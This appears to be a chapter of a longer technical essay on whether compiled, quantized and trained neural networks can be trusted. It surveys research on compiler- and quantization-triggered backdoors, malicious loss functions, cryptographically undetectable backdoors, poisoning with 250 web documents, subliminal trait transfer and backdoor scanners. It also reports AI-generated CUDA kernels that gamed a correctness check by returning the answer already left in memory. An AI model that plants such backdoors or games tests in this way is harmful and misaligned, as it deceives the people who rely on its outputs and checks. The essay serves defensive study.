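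Semantic equivalence is close to what CompCert's proof guarantees for C programs. The researchers tested for it by compiling three image classifiers with three compilers (PyTorch's torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime) for two processors, and running 100 random pictures through each version. The scores differed from the original network's in all 18 combinations, typically by less than a millionth, but the labels were always the same. So none of the compiled networks was semantically equivalent to its original, but all passed the test for observable decision equivalence. Nobody can test decision equivalence directly, because there are far too many possible pictures.

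A hundred pictures is a small sample. In a later experiment with 10,000 test pictures, Chen and colleagues found that torch.compile preserved 99.94 percent of the labels from a clean ResNet34 network on one processor. It therefore changed about six labels, and a random sample of 100 pictures would miss all six about 94 percent of the time.

Ordinary compiler bugs also escape testing. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 confirmed bugs that made torch.compile's output wrong without an error message. Another such bug disrupted the training of OLMo, a language model. Five leading testing tools together caught only 33.8 percent of the bugs in the paper's benchmark. Nobody had tried to hide these bugs, so the tools would probably do worse on bugs that an attacker had tried to hide.

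### ImpNet: a malicious compiler

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) applies Thompson's idea to neural networks. It modifies the TVM compiler to add a backdoor to a network during compilation, so the original network and its training data are clean. When an input contains the trigger, the compiled network returns the output the attacker chose.

An attacker could distribute networks that are already compiled, offer a corrupted copy of the compiler, or contribute malicious code to an open-source compiler, presented as support for a new processor.

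In text, the trigger is a pattern of repetition, such as particular distances between occurrences of the word "and". In one demonstration, a filter that normally flagged a passage as harmful accepted it when the trigger was added. A website that relied on the filter would then have published the passage. The pattern the researchers chose doesn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia, but there are only about 4.8 million possible patterns, so a determined defender who knew the scheme could try them all. In pictures, the trigger is a pattern of color changes too small to see, and it has 2³⁰⁰ possibilities, too many to search. The backdoor worked every time and didn't reduce accuracy on normal inputs.

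Most defences against backdoors in neural networks examine the training data, the weights, or the network's answers to test inputs. They miss ImpNet because it changes neither the data nor the weights, and the test inputs won't contain its trigger. Examining the compiled code is more promising. Clifford and colleagues found that the backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function in a compiled text classifier. They think someone who knew about the attack could find it there, but that searching without this knowledge is generally impractical. A user could also run the network twice, once with a little random noise added to the input, and compare the answers. The noise would destroy ImpNet's current trigger, but the second run doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives noise.

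On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Clifford and colleagues conclude that users need to assure the provenance of everything that went into a network, including the compiler and the order of the training data. They use "provenance" to mean evidence that the machine code performs the same computation as the original. They advise users of safety-critical networks to reject both networks that someone else has compiled and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify.

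### An honest compiler and a malicious network

In the attack by Chen and colleagues, the compiler is an official, unmodified version, and the attacker is instead the person who created the network. The attacker publishes the network on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. A developer downloads it, tests it and finds nothing wrong, because the backdoor appears only once the developer compiles the network.

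The attack exploits the thresholds inside a neural network. Many layers pass a number on if it is above a threshold and replace it with zero otherwise. The attacker adjusts the network so that, when the trigger is present, a number falls on one side of a threshold in the original and on the other side in the compiled version, because their arithmetic differs slightly. Later layers amplify this difference until the two versions produce different labels.

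The researchers tried this on six image classifiers with the same three compilers and two processors as before. These are the results for torch.compile on an Nvidia graphics processor:

| Network | Number of labels | Trigger produces the attacker's label before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 10 | 10.80% | 100.00% |
| VGG16 | 10 | 9.96% | 100.00% |
| ResNet18 | 100 | 1.26% | 100.00% |
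| VGG19 | 100 | 1.02% | 99.98% |
| ResNet34 | 200 | 0.71% | 99.90% |
| ResNeXt29 | 200 | 0.89% | 96.65% |

The rates before compilation are about what chance would produce. Across all 36 combinations, the trigger worked at least 96.64 percent of the time after compilation, which the paper's abstract rounds to 100 percent. On normal pictures, the original and compiled networks gave the same label at least 99.91 percent of the time. The attack made the compiled networks in the table 0.5 to 3 percentage points less accurate than clean ones, but a developer who downloads a network usually has no clean version to compare it with.

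Four backdoor detectors found nothing suspicious in the networks before compilation, although they did react to networks with a conventional backdoor. Checking a network before compilation is therefore not enough. The researchers didn't run the detectors on the compiled networks, so the result doesn't show whether the backdoor is detectable there. Detection may be harder after compilation, because some detectors need to calculate how small changes in the input affect the scores, and compiled networks usually lack the functions for this.

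Testing with a different compiler may not reveal the backdoor either. One version of the attack worked 99.79 percent of the time with torch.compile on the graphics processor, but only at the level of chance in the other five combinations of compiler and processor. A developer who tested the network on a laptop and deployed it on a server could miss the backdoor.

### Triggers that nobody planted

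Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most popular image models on Hugging Face, one of which had over 220 million downloads. They looked for inputs on which a network's two highest scores were almost equal, and checked whether compilation changed the label. When it did, they kept replacing the less important pixels with random values as long as compilation still changed the label more than 80 percent of the time. They called the remaining pixels a natural trigger, and 31 of the 100 networks had one.

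These triggers show that honest compilers can change the labels that honest networks assign, and that someone can find inputs where this happens reliably. They are not evidence that anybody tampered with the 31 networks. They are also much weaker than a planted backdoor, whose trigger is a small patch that makes the network give almost any picture the label the attacker wants. The natural triggers are large and come from pictures that the search had adjusted. The original network scored two labels almost equally for these pictures, so its own answer wasn't very reliable either. The search may also have missed triggers in the other 69 networks.

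Other researchers have found the same weakness without changing the compiler. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) showed that the unpredictable order of parallel additions on a graphics processor can by itself cause a network to misclassify an unchanged input, especially when two labels are nearly tied. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, constructed inputs that receive different labels depending on which mathematical library the network uses.

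### Room inside the tolerance

Compiled networks rarely match their originals exactly, so a practical specification has to allow some tolerance. Suppose compilation changes no score by more than ε. If the highest score leads every other score by more than 2ε, the label stays the same, because the highest score falls by at most ε and the others rise by at most ε. With ε = 0.001, compilation could change the label if the lead were 0.0015, but not if it were 0.01.

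A malicious author has two ways to exploit the small numerical differences a compiler is permitted to introduce. He can train the network to produce a near tie on an input of his choice, so that a permitted difference decides the label. He can also make the differences grow. Even if the compiler carries out every operation to within one part in ten million, seven successive layers that each multiply a difference by ten will turn an error of 0.0000001 into an error of 1.

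A backdoor can therefore stay within the tolerance. The specification leaves a choice open, as it did with the purchasing office's tied bids. Here an honest compiler makes the choice, but the network's author can run the same compiler in advance and design the network so that the choice suits him.

Unlike Chen and colleagues' attack, ImpNet replaces the network's answer outright, which exceeds any reasonable tolerance for rounding. A validator like the one for seL4 could in principle reject ImpNet's code, because it contains operations that the original network lacks. But Chen and colleagues point out that existing validation for neural-network compilers covers a limited set of transformations and mostly checks for logic errors, which their attack does not need.

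### Making the results identical

The most direct fix is to remove the tolerance. If the compiled network performs the same operations as the original, in the same order and with the same rounding, then C(x) = M(x) for every x, and an attacker has no difference to exploit. Programmers call such results bitwise reproducible.

The best evidence for this remedy comes from the attack in "Hardware-Triggered Backdoors", which makes a network label a chosen picture differently on two processors. Möller and colleagues tested it on three image classifiers and five Nvidia devices, and it nearly always worked. The exception was ResNet-18 on an A100 and a virtual partition of an A100, where the attack failed because the two devices gave bit-identical results. This is only one pair of devices, but identical scores can't lead to different labels on any pair.

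Less drastic changes to the arithmetic did not reliably stop the attack. It worked with 32-bit numbers as well as with 16-bit ones. Processing several pictures at once stopped some backdoors completely but had almost no effect on others. Switching part of the calculation to lower precision left 10 to 25 percent of the backdoors working.

Training the network a little more on clean data was much more effective, and a single step left at most 6 percent of these backdoors. It was less effective against the compiler attack. Chen and colleagues' trigger still worked 24 and 18 percent of the time on two networks with ten labels, where chance would give about 10 percent.

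Reproducibility slows the code, because it limits how compilers can reorder operations for speed. Results must also match between the developer's test machine and every machine that will run the network. Reproducibility wouldn't stop a malicious compiler, but it would make one easier to expose. If results are supposed to be identical, a single wrong digit proves that something is wrong and can't be dismissed as rounding, but the user still has to come across an input that produces one.

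### Proving a bound on the error

A user who wants to keep the faster code could try to prove a value for ε that holds for every input, then use the original network whenever the compiled network's lead is 2ε or less. In Chen and colleagues' attack, the trigger changes the scores enough to change the label, so a correct ε would have to be at least half the original network's lead on the triggered input. This ε would probably be so large that many normal inputs would also need the original network, which would be a good reason to reject the compiled one.

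The proof has to cover the arithmetic the computer actually performs. Many tools can prove that a network's label stays the same under small changes to an input, but they usually assume an ideal network with exact numbers. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error (2020)* describes inputs for which two such tools gave wrong guarantees because of rounding. Szász (2025) proved that a guarantee that holds for the ideal network can fail for the deployed one, and every tool tested missed some backdoors. Knowing the exact order of operations would help, so these proofs also benefit from reproducible arithmetic.

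### Quantization

Developers often shrink a network before deploying it by storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. This is called quantization, and it changes the network much more than reordering does. If we round every weight to one decimal place, 0.06 and 0.14 both become 0.1, so many different networks turn into the same quantized network. An attacker can start with a quantized network that has a backdoor and look for a full-precision network that quantizes to it but behaves well in tests.

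*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models (2026)* describes translation models that never confused friend with foe in tests at 16 bits, but reversed them in up to 85 percent of cases after quantization. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks (2026)* repeated an earlier attack on an image classifier, and its trigger worked over 90 percent of the time once the weights were reduced to 8 bits. The network's author carries out these attacks, but *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments (2026)* also describes attacks in which a corrupted quantization tool rounds weights in the direction that suits the attacker.

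A user can catch the corrupted tool by repeating the rounding with another program, provided the tool follows a published, deterministic rule. This check is exact and takes little compute, but it doesn't help against a malicious model author, whose backdoor appears when the tool rounds every weight correctly.

*ReQOR (2026)* proposes a defence for that case. The defence compares how the full-precision and quantized networks process harmless inputs, and repairs the internal changes that quantization causes. The user doesn't need to know the trigger, but the method treats the full-precision network as a trustworthy reference, so it doesn't protect against a backdoor present in both versions.

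Bitwise reproducibility can't make a quantized network match its original, because quantization changes the weights. The developer can instead quantize first, run all the tests and detectors on the quantized network, and then compile it with reproducible arithmetic. If reproducible arithmetic is too slow, the developer can at least test the final compiled network on the processor that will run it. Either approach prevents an attacker from passing the tests with one network and getting a different one deployed.

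The network that the developer tested is still hard to judge. A person can look for a backdoor in a compiler's source code, but nobody can read the millions or billions of numbers that make up a network's weights in that way.

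## Training pipelines

A neural network gets its weights from a training pipeline, a set of programs that collects examples, runs them through the network and adjusts the weights to improve the answers. The pipeline's output is the finished network. A bank that uses the network to approve loans relies on its weights much as the group at Bell Labs relied on the machine code its compiler produced.

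### Procedure and behavior

Let T be the training code, D the training data, and r the random seed, a number from which the computer derives all its random choices, such as the starting weights. Write T(D, r) for the weights that training produces. A user who receives weights θ could ask for either of two things:

- Procedure: θ = T(D, r).
- Behavior: for every input x, a network with the weights θ gives an acceptable answer.

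Anyone can write down the requirement on the procedure, because it consists of a program, a set of files and a number. The user can check it by repeating the training and comparing the results. The requirement on behavior is only as precise as the word "acceptable". For a network that adds numbers, a line of algebra defines the word. For one that recognizes birds, developers use a few thousand labeled photographs, which don't define acceptable answers for any other photographs. For a general language model, nobody can define the acceptable answers to everything a person might type.

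Wheeler's compiler check also showed only that a binary corresponds to its source, but a person can read that source to judge the compiler's behavior. Training code describes only how to adjust weights. Reading all of it doesn't reveal how the network will label a particular picture, because that also depends on the examples and a very long calculation. An attacker who controls the code, the seed or the data can therefore meet the requirement on the procedure and still plant a backdoor.

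### Malicious code in the loss function

During training, a piece of code called the loss function compares the network's answers with the correct ones and returns a number, the loss, which is high when the answers are bad. The pipeline then changes the weights to lower the loss. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) showed that an attacker who writes only the loss function can put a backdoor into the network.

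They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished network. He knows only what the network is for, which designs its developers might use and roughly what its data looks like. He can't change the data, and the backdoor appears even if all the data is clean, because his code makes the network learn his task alongside its real one. These are some of the results, each comparing a clean network with a backdoored one:

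| Network's real task | Effect of the backdoor | Accuracy on the real task | Success at the attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize objects in photographs | A nine-pixel pattern changes any label to "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| The same, starting from a trained network | A single pixel does this | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | A pixel pattern makes it multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
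| Count the faces in a photograph | A single pixel makes it identify four people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judge whether film reviews are positive | The name "Ed Wood" makes any review positive | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

No developer would notice a change of 0.4 percentage points or less. The number reader is a simple version of a program that cashes cheques, and its backdoor would turn 73 into 21. The film-review backdoor doesn't require the attacker to touch the input, because other people trigger it whenever they mention the name. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that similar backdoors could target programs that screen résumés.

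Suppose the pipeline runs the loss function in a strict sandbox, where it can read the network and the current examples and return one number, but can't open files, use the internet or remember earlier calls. The blind attack still works, because it only has to calculate a number from the network and the examples, as any loss function does. The sandbox can't block that number from influencing the weights without stopping the training.

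A narrower sandbox would help somewhat. If the loss function received only the network's answers and the correct labels, it couldn't run the network again, which the blind attack needs to do. Some popular software mixes the loss calculation with the network's code, so separating them would take work. Even then, the loss function would still set how much each mistake counts. A malicious one for the bank's network could give a small penalty for approving bad loans, and the finished network would approve too many of them.

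The usual defences against backdoors did not stop the attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested one that searches for small triggers, one that looks for unusual behaviour inside the network, and one that limits the influence of unusual training examples. The malicious code could train the network to evade each defence, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. The attack also uses extra time and memory, but a developer would notice this only if they knew exactly how much the training should have used.

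Code review is more promising because the malicious code is visible in the source. But when the paper appeared, three of the most popular libraries tested only that the loss had the right dimensions, not that its values were correct.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also propose an automatic check. Training software records the operations that lead from the input to the loss as a graph. An expert inspects and signs this graph once, and the pipeline compares the graph of each training step with the signed copy. The blind attack runs the network extra times, which changes the graph. The check enforces only that nobody has added computation, so it doesn't need a definition of a good network. It assumes that the attacker controls only the loss function and can't tamper with the signed graph. The researchers know of no efficient way around the check, but they haven't proved that none exists.

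### Random numbers chosen by an attacker

A bank that reads all of the training code and supplies all of the data can still receive a backdoored model if it hires another company just to do the computing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some networks, the company can hide a backdoor in the random numbers that training uses.

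In one example, a company trains a network to approve or reject loan applications and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any rejected application approved by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It then sells this service to applicants.

Let h be the network that honest training produces, and h′ the backdoored one. Both are random, because they depend on the seed. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient algorithm A that tries to tell the two apart,

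|Pr[A accepts h′] − Pr[A accepts h]| is negligible.

"Efficient" means A's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, and "negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of that size. The paper proves different results depending on whether A can see the weights.

If A can only submit inputs and look at the answers, undetectable backdoors exist for every training procedure, assuming one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and practically all cryptography depends on them. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trigger is a valid signature, so a tester has no realistic chance of producing one. Even someone who has the weights can't find an input on which the original and backdoored networks differ, but they might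 notice the signature checker in the network, because the construction doesn't hide it.

If A can see the weights and the training data, the theorem covers only particular kinds of network. The main one has a single hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed while training adjusts only the weights after it. The company can choose "random" weights that give every input a nearby trigger, and no efficient algorithm can tell these weights from truly random ones. This result assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, and many encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers rely on similar assumptions. A second construction does the same for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

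In these constructions, the company runs the prescribed code on the prescribed data, so θ = T(D, r) holds for the random numbers r that it used. The user therefore has to control r as well, as with the key generator that could return keys from its author's list.

The theorem for testers who see the weights does not cover deep networks in which training changes every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept and leave open whether its backdoor would survive further training. Neither theorem gives a network size above which detection becomes impractical, or shows that anyone has planted such a backdoor. The paper concludes that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. This is true in the sense that no efficient test can catch all of them, but those planted by cruder methods may still be easy to find.

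Adding random noise to the input can neutralize even an undetectable backdoor if its trigger is small, as with ImpNet. Here the defender adds noise several times and averages the answers. But an attacker who expects the noise can use a larger trigger. Training the network a little more isn't guaranteed to remove the backdoor either, because anyone can convert a network into a slightly larger one that gives the same answers and that the standard training method can't change at all.

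The backdoor that is invisible even in the weights is triggered by the same small change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can copy the trigger.

### Poisoned documents

Language models learn from text collected from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can therefore influence a model without touching the code or the computers that train it. This is called data poisoning. Until recently it seemed to become harder as models grew, because earlier studies assumed that the attacker needed a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 percent, which is an enormous amount for a large model.

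*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models learned from proportionally more text. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

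The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. This makes filtering harder, because a filter that removes 90 percent of an attacker's documents stops someone who publishes 250 but not someone who publishes 2,500. People can't read all the data either, because the largest model learned from 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, which would take one person roughly 1,500 years to read without a break.

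Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another, inserted during the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, made the model comply when the trigger was present. Increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on that backdoor's success.

These results don't yet amount to a complete attack on a commercial model. Producing gibberish is one of the simplest things a backdoor can do, and more complicated behavior may need more documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors they planted in the initial training would survive the safety training that developers normally add, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive. They expect the attack to become easier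 as models grow. This is plausible, but the largest model they trained from scratch is small by current standards.

Confinement can't help here, because the pipeline contains no malicious code. Treating the web as tainted would be correct, but noninterference would then require training to produce the same model whatever the web contained.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Filtering also assumes that harmful examples look different from harmless ones. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

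1. The researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without ever receiving the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student normally starts as a copy of the same model as the teacher. After training, it sometimes names cats far more often than before, even though a person who checked the training data would see only lists of numbers.

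Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They mostly trained their students with LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them. The effect was strongest when the correction was of medium size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. When one student was trained and tested with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT, 97.9 percent of its answers mentioned wolves, the teacher's favorite animal. When it was tested with the model's standard prompt, which identifies it as Qwen, only 0.9 percent did.

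Other experiments also suggest the effect is limited. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the original method worked clearly in only one of four models and failed to pass on the more complicated idea that AI is superior to humans. But *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect in models that process pictures as well as text, where it became stronger with more training data.

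The evidence doesn't quite support the claim that subliminal learning is only a product of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains the versions that customers order. The effect's dependence on the prompt is not entirely reassuring, because a student that prefers wolves only under one system prompt has, in effect, a backdoor triggered by that prompt. A company that tests its model under a different prompt would miss it.

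A preference for wolves is harmless, but attackers can build on the idea. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a related form of data poisoning that survived all 11 data-filtering defences tested.

### Scanning finished models

If inspecting the inputs to training isn't enough, a user can examine the finished model for backdoors. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organization, announced a program for this in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is fast but becomes much less effective on large models. The other works backwards from the model's answers to find an input that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computation but was arguably more successful.

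According to the report, backdoors in large language models are an unsolved problem. Traditional methods are impractical because these models accept so many inputs and a trigger can be as vague as the topic of a conversation. Models that nobody has tampered with also develop accidental weaknesses that work like backdoors, as some image models on Hugging Face did, so a detector may flag them too. Even after finding a backdoor, nobody can be sure they have removed it completely.

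Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that avoids searching through all possible inputs. Language models memorize some of their training text, and backdoored ones tend to memorize the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner relies on this by giving the model the formatting symbols that normally mark the parts of a conversation, which often makes it repeat pieces of its training data. The scanner then picks out suspicious phrases and tests each one. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the input and give nearly the same answer every time. Parts of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

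Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models backdoored to write insecure code, and that it offers no formal guarantee.

The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it on models they reach only through a company's servers. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same answer, and less well on those whose output varies, such as backdoors that make a model write insecure code in many different ways. *ToxScreen* (2026) adds that the method assumes a single fixed trigger phrase. An attacker could avoid using one, or train the model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger.

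An experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) shows how much the type of trigger matters. The backdoor in this experiment responds to an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. When the model generated 512 texts without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. A scanner can't extract a phrase that the model doesn't repeat, although the experiment tested only the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the complete scanner.

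Detecting a backdoor when it activates may be easier. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple detectors, reading the internal activity of deliberately backdoored models, almost perfectly separated harmful from normal behavior. As with a safety monitor, the user doesn't have to know the trigger in advance. But an attacker who knew about the detector could train the model to evade it.

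These results are consistent with the theorems on undetectable backdoors because the researchers didn't use the cryptography that the theorems rely on. They planted their backdoors by ordinary training on poisoned examples.

### Removal without detection

A user might be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their method extends the self-correcting programs described earlier.

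In one example, a tax office buys a network to choose which returns an inspector should examine. The network is right about 90 percent of the time, but its author has made it approve certain people's returns. To judge one suspicious return, the office instead runs the network on several random returns, which the network probably classifies correctly, and combines the answers.

This works only if a simple mathematical rule connects the right answers for different inputs. The paper proves results for cases where the correct function is close to linear or polynomial, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes short decision trees. It assumes nothing about the network, which could come from a malicious author. The method guarantees that the user gets essentially the same answers whether or not the network had a backdoor. Adding noise to an input gives a weaker guarantee, because the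 attacker can corrupt the answers for all inputs near the one he is targeting.

The researchers also prove that some assumption about the truth is unavoidable. A nearly linear rule is at least imaginable for a tax office, but nobody knows a rule that would give the right answer to one legal question from the answers to several random ones. The simpler the truth is, the easier it also becomes for users to train their own network, and the method is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than that. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day protect real systems.

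### Repeating or proving the training

The simplest way to check the requirement on the procedure is to train the model again and compare the weights. This costs as much as the original training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the largest model in the poisoning experiments needed about 2 × 10²² operations. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would take about 14,000 hours, which would cost roughly $28,000 to $42,000 at two or three dollars an hour. The leading commercial models need thousands of times as much computation, so very few outsiders could afford to repeat their training.

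The weights will match exactly only if the arithmetic is reproducible, because rounding differences accumulate in a long training run. If the user accepts weights that are merely close, an attacker can try to hide a backdoor in the difference.

Repeating only part of the training takes less computation. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model, at step 71,000, and trained it on poisoned text for up to 300 more steps. Suppose an attacker secretly does this during a run of 142,000 steps. If the trainer saves a copy of the weights every 300 steps, there are about 470 stretches to check. If the attacker tampered with only one, a user who repeats a random tenth of them has about a 10 percent chance of catching him.

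Saving the weights after every step makes the check much stronger. If the user then repeated a random 1 percent of the steps, the sample would include at least one of the 300 bad ones about 95 percent of the time. But this model has 6.9 billion weights, so the copies would fill about two petabytes, even at two bytes per weight. The attacker could also swap in different weights between two steps, and to catch that, the user would have to look for an unusually large jump from one copy to the next.

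A trainer could instead supply a mathematical proof that the computation was correct, which the user can check with little effort. Such a proof resembles the certificates that solvers provide, but it covers a whole training run. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that producing one takes considerably more work than the training itself, and hoped that the technology would improve. They also noted that the proof has to cover the random numbers used in training. The user could choose these numbers, the trainer could prove that they were drawn fairly, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

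These checks establish only that θ = T(D, r). They protect a company against an untrusted owner of the computers it rents, but not against the author of the loss function, whose code is part of T, or against someone who published 250 documents that are now part of D. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this limit and consider it much harder to protect a user who also depends on the trainer's expertise.

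### Training code written by AI systems

Few organizations write their whole training pipeline themselves. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe pipelines that combine a company's own code with commercial modules and open-source projects, which dozens of people may update. AI systems increasingly write the code too.

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and the second is based on ratings made by its own models. The first covers all kinds of software, so it doesn't show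 how much of the training code Claude wrote.

The figures are not evidence that Claude has added anything malicious. But a model that writes the training code for its successor is in a similar position to Thompson's compiler. A backdoored model could write a loss function that gives the next model the same backdoor. This would be much harder than Thompson's attack. His compiler only had to recognize a familiar program and insert stored text, while the model would have to write working attack code for a pipeline that engineers keep changing.

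Developers can also read the training code, an advantage Thompson's victims lacked. They can review the loss function, compare its graph with a signed copy, and choose the random seed themselves. They can't easily copy Wheeler's method of using a second, independent tool, because two honest teams that each write their own training code will get different weights, so a difference isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

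Reading the code is not enough if the older model also produces some of the training data. Developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones. In the experiments on subliminal learning, models picked up another model's traits from answers that were only lists of numbers.

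## Language models that write programs

Like a compiler, a language model that writes programs generates code, but it starts from a request in English instead of source code. CompCert's proof relates a compiled program to its source, which is possible because both have an exact meaning. A request such as "write our payroll program" has no exact meaning, and many different programs would be reasonable answers to it.

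Developers often run these models in a sandbox. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of the company's model Claude wrote a compiler. Each copy worked in a container, a closed-off environment on a computer, without internet access. The containers protected Carlini's machine while the models worked, but they don't protect anybody who later uses the compiler. A user needs some reason to trust the program itself, usually that it passed tests.

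### Programs accepted because they pass tests

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, contained 535,496 lines of Zig by 2026, not counting comments. Zig programmers must manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes caused many of Bun's bugs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he had Claude translate all the Zig code into Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time. One copy wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied their corrections.

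Bun had no specification, so Sumner relied on its existing tests and on the old code, which the first reviewers compared with the new. The tests are in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they could run on either version. On Linux they made almost 1.4 million checks. Some tests start thousands of processes or fill the disk, so Sumner isolated the test runs too, but that only kept them from disrupting the machine. He accepted the port when every test passed on all six platforms.

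The tests missed at least 19 new bugs, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the Zig version performed a necessary step inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether a condition holds. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, so the step was lost too. Some web pages then failed to update while developers were editing them, although the debug build worked. Another bug came from a temporary number that Claude had left in the code, which reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects needed more.

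For ordinary use, the port seems to work well. Anthropic has shipped it inside its programming tool Claude Code since June 2026, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the tool. But the tests would be poor protection against an untrusted author. Claude could read them, and it kept changing the code until they passed. A malicious model that could read the tests would know which inputs they never use. Claude's reviewers were copies of the same model, so they might have let a backdoor through. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, but the change added about a million lines.

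Carlini's compiler has about 100,000 lines and cost just under $20,000 to produce. It can build a working Linux kernel and passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites. According to Willison (2026), Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

Test suites, existing programs and GCC took the place of a specification. When the agents all got stuck on the same bug while compiling the Linux kernel, Carlini wrote a script that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the script could narrow the fault down to a few files. This test finds bugs that stop Linux from working, but Thompson's backdoored compiler would have passed it, because a system with his backdoor works normally for anyone who doesn't type his password.

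Carlini warns that the tests must be "nearly perfect", since Claude will otherwise solve the wrong problem. For example, Claude's compiler could not make the code that starts Linux on PC processors small enough, so it calls GCC for that part, which Carlini describes as cheating. The kernel still starts, so a test that checks only for that would pass.

The AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025, shows how a flawed test can make slow programs look fast. In this system, language models write kernels, small programs for Nvidia's graphics processors, and a search keeps the fastest ones. Sakana reported that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the usual PyTorch versions. A script timed each kernel and compared its output with PyTorch's, so PyTorch's answers on the test inputs served as the specification. When outsiders ran the kernels, one with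 a claimed speed-up of about 150 times was roughly three times slower than PyTorch.

Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a way around the correctness check. The check calculated the correct answer first and left it in memory, so a kernel could return that memory as its own output without doing the calculation. Nobody had asked the models to cheat, but the search rewarded any kernel that looked correct and fast.

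If the script had calculated PyTorch's answer in a separate process, the kernel could not have found it. As with the robot's safety monitor, a check works only if the untrusted code can't interfere with it. But even a perfectly isolated test would miss a kernel that misbehaves only under rare conditions.

### How a proof replaces trust in the author

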